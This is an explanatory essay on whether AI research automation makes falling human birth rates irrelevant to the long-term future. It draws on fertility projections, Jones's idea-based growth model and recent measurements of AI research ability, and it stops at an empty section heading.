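# Do AI and digital minds make falling human birth rates irrelevant to the long-term future?

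## What population projections show, and why human numbers might matter

Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in 1950 to a little above two. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that two-thirds of people now live in a country where the average is below two. If birth rates stay that low, world population will peak within the lifetime of today's children and then shrink. In *Debate*, the philosopher Chappell (2025) separates two questions that bear on whether this matters for the long-term future: an empirical one about how people affect one another, and an ethical one about whether human lives have value in themselves.

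People may have instrumental value as producers, because they do the research, building and nursing that everyone's living standards depend on. Their lives may also have value for their own sake, because a good life is worth living for the person who lives it, regardless of what it does for anyone else.

Some people expect AI systems to supply the ideas and labour that humans now provide. Others expect digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and might be conscious or matter morally, to outnumber humans and carry most of the future's value. Either could happen without the other. For example, a world with many AI systems doing research and very few people could be rich and still, on some moral views, be a great loss.

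The issue matters most for longtermism, which is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). Longtermists often start by estimating how many people could live in the future. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at any time for 500 million years, which comes to about 50 million billion lives. In *With a Whimper*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, the economists Geruso and Spears estimate that there would be about 30 billion future lives if the whole world settled at the recent birth rate of the United States.

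### The measures

The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. It can mislead because it dips when women postpone children, even if they end up with as many as their mothers had. Completed cohort fertility avoids this problem by counting the children that women born in a given year actually had, and it determines whether generations shrink. But nobody will know the figure for women born in 2000 until about 2045.

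Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation is as large as the last. It is a little above two children per woman because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, and because some girls die before they can have children. It is higher where more girls die. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, cite estimates of 2.39 for the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 2.09 for richer Kerala. Depopulation means a fall in world population that continues generation after generation.

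### From birth rates to head counts

Demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They start from a table of how many men and women are alive in each five-year age group. To project five years forward, they multiply each group by the share that will survive and move the survivors into the next age group. They then multiply the number of women in each childbearing group by the birth rate for that age, divide the total births into boys and girls, and enter them as the youngest group. They repeat these steps for each later five-year period. The method leaves little room for error over a few decades, since most of the mothers of 2050 are already alive.

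In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) ran this calculation for 236 countries, far past the point where official projections stop. Up to 2100, they follow the no-migration version of the United Nations' 2022 medium projection. After that, they move each country's fertility by 3% every five years until it reaches a common long-run level, and they let life expectancy rise to 100. Raising it to 120 hardly changes the result, because most of the extra years come after childbearing. Their main scenario sets long-run fertility at 1.66, the American rate in 2020, which they chose because it is familiar and do not offer as a forecast.

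About 120 billion humans have been born so far. In the 1.66 scenario, only about 26 billion more follow, so four-fifths of all human births have already happened. Annual births fall from about 135 million in 2022 to below 20 million around 2345.

With replacement fertility at 2.05 children per woman, a rate of 1.66 makes each generation 1.66 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.81 times the size of the last. After *n* generations, the population is 0.81ⁿ of its original size. It halves in about 3.3 generations, or just under a century at thirty years per generation. After ten generations, or three hundred years, 12% is left.

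In the 2023 working-paper version of their chapter, Geruso and Spears run the same projection at five rates, which shows how much depends on the choice of 1.66. The figures below come from their table, except the halving times, which follow from the arithmetic just given.

| Long-run fertility | Place near that rate in 2023 | Share of all births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Halving time |
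|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2495 | 2660 | 160 years |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2345 | 2445 | 99 years |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2275 | 2345 | 67 years |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2240 | 2280 | 39 years |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2235 | 2270 | 29 years |

Geruso and Spears conclude that any fertility rate much below two leads to a very similar end. They are right about the share of births already past, but largely because the 120 billion past births far exceed the difference between roughly 20 billion births to come at a rate of 1.0 and roughly 35 billion at 1.8. All five scenarios also share the same path until 2100. The dates differ much more. Births fall below 20 million a year in 2235 at the lowest rate in the table and in 2495 at the highest, and that 260-year gap matters a great deal for judging whether AI will arrive first.

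A newer projection has similar results but a wider range. Samir KC, a demographer at the research institute IIASA, has extended to 2300 a set of scenarios widely used in climate research. In the central scenario, with long-run fertility at 1.75 children per woman, population peaks around 2080 and falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). Across all the scenarios KC examined, the highest total in 2100 is only 1.6 times the lowest, but by 2300 the totals range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

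### When the peak comes

*World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN's most recent full projection, has world population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The data site Voronoi gives the peak year as 2084. The UN still listed the 2024 revision as its flagship projection in September 2026. The revision puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

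Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the UN's population projections are still too high. He told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that world population would peak in 2055 and that world fertility had probably dropped below replacement in 2023. His projection almost exactly matches the UN's low-fertility scenario. His paper with Patrick Norrick puts the peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put replacement fertility worldwide closer to 2.2 births per woman than 2.1, because child mortality is higher in poor countries, and world fertility is now at about that level. They also point to 37 countries that recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

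Recent errors in UN projections support Fernández-Villaverde's view. The UN expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. Still, nobody can be sure which year global fertility fell below replacement, because birth records in parts of sub-Saharan Africa are poor. The thirty years between the competing dates for peak population matter far more to pension systems than to the course of the population over the next five centuries, which depends on whether fertility ever recovers.

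### Will fertility recover by itself?

An obvious objection is that these projections extend a recent trend over centuries. The political scientist Dave Karpf raises a version of it in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, which criticizes *After the Spike*, the 2025 book by Spears and Geruso. He says they dismiss out of hand the possibility that later generations will want different things, and calls the result "sloppy futurism".

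The complaint is partly unfair. The 1.66 scenario stops the downward trend rather than extending it, and even requires fertility to rise in countries that held 38% of the world's people in 2023. Spears and colleagues also say plainly that their results are conditional on fertility staying low. But Karpf has a point about how far ahead the projections look. Geruso and Spears defend demographic forecasting by noting that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 missed by only 3.6%. That projection covered 35 years and was helped by population momentum, since many of the people who would become parents in those years were already alive in 1990. Over longer spans the record is poor. In 2004 the UN published projections to 2300 in which world population levelled off at about 9 billion, and within a decade demographers were questioning the assumption behind them. So far the surprises have mostly been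 in the direction of fewer births, which gives Spears and Geruso some support but hardly shows that anyone can forecast population to 2300.

Their best evidence is that, among women born since 1950, completed cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and has not since climbed back to two in any of them. Their 2026 article, described in the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), counts 24 countries and again finds no return to replacement. Governments have tried to force birth rates up. Romania, for example, banned abortion and put modern contraception out of reach. The annual fertility rate jumped for a short time, but the number of children women had over their lives did not change.

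The absence of any recovery among the 27 countries is weaker evidence than it sounds. The database behind the count covers women born no later than 1979, which gives each country at most thirty birth years in which to recover. Most of the countries are rich and went through similar changes at similar times, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent trials. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, found that fertility had risen again after a low point in 47 countries and territories. The average gain was only 0.20 children, but Georgia, Kazakhstan and Seychelles returned to above replacement. None of those three is among the 34 countries that Geruso and Spears took from the database for their study of childlessness. The rebounds are in annual rates, which changes in the timing of births can inflate, so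 they may not last. Still, they show that the finding of no recoveries holds for a particular measure in a particular set of countries.

Geruso and Spears say nobody has found a force that pulls fertility towards two. Couples choose their own family size, and no couple chooses the average. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for fifty years with no sign of such a pull. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) add in *Terra Incognita* that because children come in whole numbers, small changes in preference shift the average a lot. Suppose that of nine women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. Their average is 1.67. If three of the mothers of two had stopped at one, it would be 1.33.

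A more serious objection comes from evolution. A small group, such as the Amish, might keep having large families while the rest of the population shrinks. If the group starts at 1% of the population, averages 4.1 children per woman, and every child stays, it doubles each generation while the rest shrink to 81% of their previous size. The group then equals the rest in size after about five generations. On these assumptions, depopulation ends on its own within two centuries.

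The argument that high-fertility groups will reverse population decline fails on its assumptions, or at least the reversal would be slow. Geruso and Spears note that "high fertility" once meant six children and now often means 2.5. At 2.5, a group must retain more than 82% of its children to maintain its numbers, and some children leave. Geruso and Spears cite the economist Tom Vogl, who found that in populations with fertility below three, differences in family size between groups raise the overall rate by about 4% on average, which would lift a rate of 1.66 to 1.73. They also cite simulations by Warren in which a persistently fertile minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

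Seven centuries is too late to prevent the decline in the table, but a population that starts growing again from a low base can add births without any obvious limit. The argument from heredity therefore weakens the total of 26 billion, and the claim that humanity is four-fifths over, more than it weakens the forecast of a much smaller world in 2300 or 2400. Two other demographers, Raftery and Ševčíková, put the chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300 at 90%. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are more guarded about whether birth rates will recover. They write "We do not know", expect a small rebound at most, and accept that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could overturn that guess.

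### What a smaller population would cost

If fertility returned to replacement, the population would eventually level off, but this would not reverse the earlier decline. Spears and colleagues modelled how the timing of such a recovery affects the final population. If the recovery begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, after fifty more years of very low fertility, the population can settle at between 2 and 4 billion. In the 1.66 scenario, each thirty-year delay cuts the final population by about 19%. Starting from 8 billion, that means about 1.5 billion fewer people alive at any one time, for as long as the population stays level. Someone who values lives for their own sake will count this as a loss even if the smaller world is just as comfortable.

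Spears and Geruso hold a view of that kind, but in their chapter they set it aside and argue on instrumental grounds. They argue that a smaller population can specialise less, has fewer buyers to share the fixed costs of modern industry, and produces fewer new ideas. The shortage of new ideas is the core of the stagnation argument. A population of a few million, or a few hundred million, might also fail to survive a disaster that a population of billions could survive. They suggest 10 million births a year, a level last seen around 800 BCE, as a marker of danger, but admit that the number is arbitrary.

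They grant that an optimist might expect machines to raise children, or future lives to be lived by minds without human bodies. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that this will happen within the next 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has collapsed.

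## Growth theory: can AI researchers replace a shrinking population?

The stagnation argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call ideas non-rival because of this. In the talk *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) contrasts a barrel of oil, which only one person can burn, with the recipe for a vaccine, which everyone can use at the same time. Spears makes the same point with antibiotics in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dean Spears on the Case for People*. A sick child uses up the pill but not the formula for making it.

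A person's potential income therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. Eight billion people can all use the same knowledge of chemistry as four billion could, and there are twice as many people who could add to it.

### Jones's ceiling on income

In a 2022 paper with the same title as the talk, Jones turned this into a model with three parts:

- Income per person is A^σ, where A is the stock of knowledge and σ measures how strongly knowledge raises income.
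- Knowledge grows at the proportional rate α·N^λ·A^(−β), where N is the population and α is a constant.
- Population falls at a steady rate η, so N = N₀·e^(−ηt).

The idea production function is the equation for the growth of knowledge. If λ is below 1, people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, meaning that the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement the more people already know. In Jones's model, everyone has some chance of having a useful idea while doing ordinary work, and there is no separate class of scientists.

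With a constant population, income in this model rises forever, though more and more slowly. With a shrinking one it hits a ceiling. To find the ceiling, multiply both sides of the knowledge equation by A^β. The left side becomes the rate at which A^β/β changes, and the right side becomes α·N₀^λ·e^(−ληt), which depends only on time. Added up from today into the endless future, the right side comes to α·N₀^λ/(λη), a finite number. So A^β can only ever rise by β times that amount. Divide by today's A^β, write g for today's growth rate of income and γ for λσ/β, and convert knowledge into income:

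final income ÷ today's income = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

In Jones's example, income initially grows at 2% a year and population falls at 1%, with γ = 1/3 and λ = 1. This makes g/(γη) equal to 6, so income levels off at about 1.9 times today's level (the cube root of 7). After a century it reaches about 1.7 times today's level. In the older growth models, where ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), the ceiling is e^(g/η), or about 7.4 times today's level.

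The ceiling changes little with the birth rate. At 1.66 children per woman, population eventually falls by about 0.7% a year, and the ceiling under the same formula is 2.1. At one child per woman, which is close to China's recent rate, population falls by 2.4% a year and the ceiling is 1.5. The stagnation argument therefore depends much more on whether fertility stays below replacement than on how far below it is.

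Jones argues that a shrinking population cannot live off the capital it inherits, because machines wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more while the population shrinks by perhaps 1%. Land is a better argument for a smaller population, since it doesn't wear out and each person would have more of it. But Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, modelled scarce natural resources and new ideas together, and concluded that a slightly larger population would probably still raise income per person in the long run.

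The past seventy years provide only weak evidence against Jones's stagnation argument. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in GDP per working-age adult. These countries also had more labour-saving patents, which suggests that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to invent machines. This is good evidence that an ageing country need not grow poorer. But a country with few births can use what the rest of the world invents, and the world's population was growing throughout. Comparing countries therefore cannot show what would happen if every country shrank at once.

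### Why a longtermist would worry about a plateau

A plateau could be dangerous even at nearly twice today's income. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill fears that humanity might get stuck at a stage where it can build terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them. Kuruc (2023), an economist who works with Spears and Geruso, summarises the worry in the talk *Population Flows and the Speed of History* as a prolonged period of high existential risk. The danger grows with the length of the stagnation. If the chance of a final catastrophe were, hypothetically, 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century of stagnation but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

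MacAskill concludes that having children and raising them well can help the long-term future, because the children may contribute to progress. He also sees that AI could make this argument obsolete. If machines could do research, humanity could add researchers the way it adds factories. In 2022 he thought this might let humanity escape stagnation, but that it might not come in time.

Jones's model suggests that AI would have more than two centuries to arrive "in time". Parents do not take into account the ideas that their children might give to strangers, so a planner who did would want more births. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, the ideas of one more child count for less, and eventually even the planner would let the population dwindle. In Jones's main calibration, where population falls by 0.5% a year, that point comes when productivity growth drops to about 0.1%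 a year. Starting from 2%, growth would take about 260 years to fall that far under his equations.

### Adding AI to the equation

Jones accepts that AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising as the population falls. How much AI would have to contribute depends on how its research combines with people's. Three versions of his equation illustrate the range but are not forecasts. In each, total research effort R replaces N, and AI research effort M grows at rate m. Whenever R grows at a steady rate, income growth settles at γ times that rate.

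In the first case, AI is a perfect substitute for human researchers, so R = N + M. As the human population shrinks, M eventually makes up nearly all of R, and income growth tends to γm regardless of how fast the population falls. With m = 10% and γ = 1/3, that is 3.3% a year. Even a fixed number of AI researchers would remove the ceiling, for the same reason that a constant human population does.

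Suppose that R = N^(1−a)·M^a, where a is the weight of AI in research. People and AI each make the other more productive, and effort grows at a·m − (1−a)·η. With m = 10% and η = 1%, an AI weight of only about 9% is enough to prevent stagnation. But to keep income growing at 2% a year, effort has to grow at 6%, which requires a weight of about 64%.

The outlook is worse if every discovery needs some human judgement or permission that no machine can supply, so that R is the smaller of N and M. Once AI is plentiful, research effort then shrinks with the population, and income again has a ceiling. AI can still raise that ceiling. If it made every human researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, income would level off at about 3.9 times today's level instead of 1.9.

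*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, helps show that a permanent bottleneck is a strong assumption. It treats production as a long list of tasks, none of which is easy to do without. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady without exploding, because the tasks that are hard to automate limit total output. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears. Machines then build more machines, and income per person can rise even without new ideas.

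The same reasoning applies to research. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain. If machines take over 3% of the remaining human tasks each year while the population falls by 1%, the number of people on each remaining task grows by about 2% a year. So a human bottleneck brings back stagnation only if automation stalls or is slower than population decline.

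### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably do far more than prevent stagnation, bringing a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They note that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI's growth hardly affects the combined total while AI's contribution is small, but the combined growth rate rises sharply once that contribution rivals the human one.

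Their estimate of AI's pace multiplies several trends. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after the main training run contribute roughly another threefold gain a year. The combined effect is equivalent to training computation growing more than thirtyfold a year.

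Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of the research effort the conclusion requires. A century of 2% growth multiplies income by a little over seven. To fit that into ten years, with γ = 1/3 and λ = 1, research effort would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year from today's level, ending almost six thousand times as large. This is well below thirtyfold a year, but the thirtyfold figure measures improvement in models, not the number of researchers, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks.

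The calculation also assumes that the trends continue up to and beyond the point where AI matches people, and that a shortage of thinking limits research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the second assumption holds better in some fields than in others. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Economists have estimated λ and β from an era when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the same values would hold for a six-thousandfold expansion.

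The estimate could be far off and the stagnation argument would still fail. A population that shrinks by 1% a year loses about a tenth of its people in a decade. If AI took fifty years instead of ten to deliver that century of progress, the size of the human population would still have had little effect on it.

Growth models from 2026 differ mainly in what they assume people will go on doing. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and derive a condition under which growth keeps accelerating. A one-sector version of the idea follows from Jones's equation. If a 1% increase in knowledge raises AI research effort by more than β/λ per cent (3% on his numbers), each advance adds more than enough effort to offset the growing difficulty of the next, and growth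 accelerates even with no people in the equation.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier result in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge and human brains recombine it into new ideas. Faster AI can slow innovation at intermediate levels of knowledge, because it filters out material that would later have proved useful. But Mi, Xie and colleagues assume that only humans can recombine knowledge, and an AI that could do both jobs would not need human brains.

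AI could also change the birth rate. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models families who choose how many children to have, and finds that better AI raises wages and, modestly, fertility. The result reverses if AI substitutes for labour strongly enough. Yango considers that implausible because it would require far more substitution than standard estimates suggest, but future AI may replace workers far more readily than the technologies behind those estimates did. In any case, a modest rise would not bring a fertility rate of 1.66 back to replacement.

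### Colleagues and customers

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Spears responds to the claim that AI makes people unnecessary for progress by pointing out that new tools, from the waterwheel to the spreadsheet, have often made people more productive instead of replacing them. If AI complements people in this way, extra people become more valuable, though he doesn't claim to know that it will.

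He may well be right that people and AI are complements, but it doesn't follow that growth will stagnate. In the version with R = N^(1−a)·M^a, they are complements in his sense, because more AI raises the value of each extra researcher. Yet growth continues as the population shrinks, provided AI's weight exceeds 9%. Stagnation returns only if people are indispensable, and the fact that a waterwheel helps millers doesn't show that people are indispensable.

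Complementarity does support the weaker claim that a smaller population makes people noticeably poorer, even though growth continues. With AI and people weighted equally, a population half the size has about 11% less income per person at any given date in the long run, because ideas arrive later.

Spears's other reply concerns demand. Many things, such as a restaurant, a bus route or a specialist clinic for a rare disease, have fixed costs that somebody must cover before anyone can have them. Other people who want the same things as you help cover those costs. Spears doubts that AI will want the same things, even if it supplies the labour.

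This argument is better because it doesn't depend on who has the ideas. A business with a fixed cost F that earns a margin k on each customer needs F/k customers to survive. AI can reduce F where the fixed cost is mostly skilled work, such as designing a drug or writing software. To keep a product viable with the 12% of customers left after three hundred years in the 1.66 scenario, its fixed cost has to fall by about 0.7% a year relative to the margin, which is a modest pace for anything that AI can design. The fixed costs of sewers and railways are harder to reduce because they are for pipes and track. The viability of these services depends on how close together people live as well as how many there are, and a shrinking country can keep its cities full for some time if people move there from villages. AI systems may not replace human customers for food, but they use electricity and computer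 chips and can help pay the fixed costs of producing them.

A related argument holds that bigger markets make research more profitable. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, tested this in a simple model where people choose between ordinary work and searching for ideas to patent. A larger population makes a patent more valuable, but it raises wages just as much, so the share of people who choose research stays the same. A larger population still has more researchers, but Jones's equation already includes them. On the demand side, the only remaining loss from a smaller population is in variety and local services, which would affect people with unusual needs most.

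### When more people also hasten danger

Kuruc and the economist Loren Fryxell have developed a model in which faster progress may not be a benefit. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuruc gave a deliberately oversimplified example. Suppose it takes 200 billion human lives' worth of progress to invent a technology so dangerous that humanity dies out soon afterwards. Extra people today would bring the invention and the extinction forward, without changing how many people ever live or the average quality of their lives.

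Kuruc (2024) shows mathematically that if λ = 1, knowledge depends only on the total number of person-years lived so far. Doubling the population brings a cure for cancer sooner, but twice as many people are alive in each year before it arrives, so the number of person-years lived without the cure stays the same.

Jones's ceiling of 1.9 times today's income is then the income that about 800 billion person-years of thinking can achieve, since that is how many person-years remain for a population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1% a year. Kuruc writes that growth ends "because and exactly when" nobody is left to have ideas. On this account, a smaller population doesn't make the people who do live any poorer, so the harm of depopulation lies almost entirely in the lives that never happen.

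Whether extra people increase the total number of lives then depends on what ends humanity. If an asteroid will strike on a fixed date, a larger population means more lives before then. If a deadly invention ends humanity, the effect depends on λ. When λ = 1, extra people don't change the total. When λ is below 1, as Jones and others usually assume, they bring the invention forward less than proportionally, so the total rises. If researchers gain from working alongside one another and λ is above 1, extra people reduce the total.

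Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, challenge the assumption that danger arises only when knowledge reaches a certain level. They point out that if a risky technology already exists, standing still is not safe. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies may spend more on safety, so the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Because nuclear weapons already exist, this starting point is closer to the actual world than one in which all the danger lies ahead. Their argument also gives some formal support to MacAskill's worry about a long plateau. Kuruc thinks that a neutral effect may be the most likely case, but that across all the cases more people probably means more lives. He put his agreement that depopulation is bad at 60%.

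AI changes this calculation too, because if machines do most of the research, the size of the human population barely affects when dangerous technology arrives. Extra people then neither bring the danger sooner nor shorten the risky period that worries MacAskill. They still add lives before the technology arrives, as in Kuruc's limiting case where λ is zero, so the case for more births depends on whether those lives are worth having for their own sake.

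## Measurements and forecasts: will AI arrive before depopulation bites?

AI can make human numbers irrelevant to progress only if it arrives in time. Geruso and Spears accept that it might, but warn that "depopulation could win the race".

The economist Robin Hanson thinks depopulation will probably take effect before human-level AI arrives. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he expects the economy to decline and innovation to pause for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. World population would grow again only through insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish, who would lose little by resisting new technology when hardly any was being developed. Hanson mentions human-level AI before the pause only as an "off chance". He wrote this before the AI results of 2026, which make that chance look much better.

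Scott Alexander took a very different view in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. He argued that other factors would overwhelm any loss of innovation from a smaller population, and the factor he had in mind was the growing difficulty of science, not AI. He guesses that without more researchers, scientific progress would become about ten times slower each century. If innovation is going to fall to 10% of its current level by 2100 anyway, a population 30% smaller would reduce it to 7%, and Alexander finds it hard to worry about the difference.

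Jones's equation supports this argument for the next few decades but not for the next few centuries. In his example of a shrinking population, growth falls from 2% a year to about 0.45% after forty years. With a constant population it would fall to about 0.6%, so most of the early slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. After three hundred years, growth is about 0.1% with a constant population, roughly seven times the 0.015% with a shrinking one.

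Alexander says his real argument is that a technological singularity, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless, will probably come before 2100. He expects AI to cause it, or failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence, and gives a 5–10% chance that neither does. So he does rely on AI rather than on the difficulty of science, though for a different reason than his remark about "other factors" suggests.

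### How well AI does research

The research group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026.

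These figures are rough, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure comes from a harder set of tasks, but it is close to her original guess.

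A bigger limitation is that time horizons cover work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). One of the solutions disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

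Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding by having the same coding agent carry out experiments proposed by models and by 24 human experts. The experiments addressed eight open-ended problems in AI research, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

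The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of speed, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Quality is probably the better guide to whether AI can replace a missing generation of scientists, since the stagnation argument concerns discoveries that nobody makes. But even a doubling every 14.6 months is very fast compared with population change.

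Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. The test measures skilled use of known methods, so it can't show whether AI would supply the rarer ideas that open up a new field. It also provided quick, reliable scoring, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

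TasteVal doesn't test the choice of what to study, and AI does worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so a model would score lower for having a better idea than the researchers.

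People disagree about how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR investigated Anthropic, which makes Claude, and estimated that the capabilities of its models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate.

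Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The two companies may differ, or the effect may be so recent that reports a few months apart reach different conclusions.

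Nearly all this evidence comes from software, mathematics and AI research, while living standards also depend on medicine, energy and farming. The evidence shows that AI can already do much of the work of some researchers, but little of it is directly about laboratory work or clinical trials.

### Forecasts and demographic dates

Some forecasts put full automation of AI research about a year away. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency doubled every three months on eight small problems. When they entered that doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that efficiency at large laboratories grows at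 the same rate.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That is still about fifteen years before the earliest projected peak in world population and more than forty years before the UN's. Depopulation would also not have serious effects until after the peak, since the UN projects that the world will have more people in 2100 than it does today.

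A median of 2040 leaves an even chance of a later date. The stagnation argument depends on the chance that AI still can't do most research in 2100 or 2200, and few forecasters estimate that. Alexander's 5–10% comes closest, but it covers only cases where genetic engineering also fails, so his estimate of the chance that AI fails must be at least as high.

### What could reverse the order

A slowdown in AI would have to be severe to let depopulation come first. At the current pace, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in less than two years. If each doubling took three years instead of 3.6 months, they would reach that length around 2045, still before the population peak. Depopulation could come first if AI progress stalled completely. AI might reach the limit of what developers can train it to do with checkable answers, or developers might run out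 of affordable chips and electricity, and a solution within a century is not guaranteed.

Governments could also stop the laboratories, as Mowshowitz points out, or the laboratories could stop themselves. A pause of ten or twenty years would hardly affect the comparison. A ban would have to last most of a century, in every country able to make or buy advanced chips, before a shortage of human researchers began to matter much. If the ban covered only systems more capable than today's, people could still use existing ones for research.

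A catastrophe could more quickly put depopulation ahead of AI. Modern chips depend on many specialised firms, and a war that destroyed those firms might leave too few skilled people to rebuild the industry. The size of the surviving population would then matter a great deal, as Geruso and Spears argue. Mowshowitz thinks AI would likely kill everyone if automation came as fast as Todd's extrapolation implies. If that happened, birth rates would no longer matter.

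Some tasks may also require people because of law, custom or the nature of the work. A drug trial needs human patients, for example, no matter how capable the AI that designed the drug. These tasks would stop growth only if automation of other work were too slow to free people for them.

Population decline may itself encourage automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose populations aged faster adopted more industrial robots, which do factory work that younger and middle-aged people mostly do. This makes a shortage of welders less worrying. But their study, like the evidence on labour-saving patents, compares countries that can buy one another's inventions, so it can't show that a world short of scientists would automate science.

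### How AI might change birth rates

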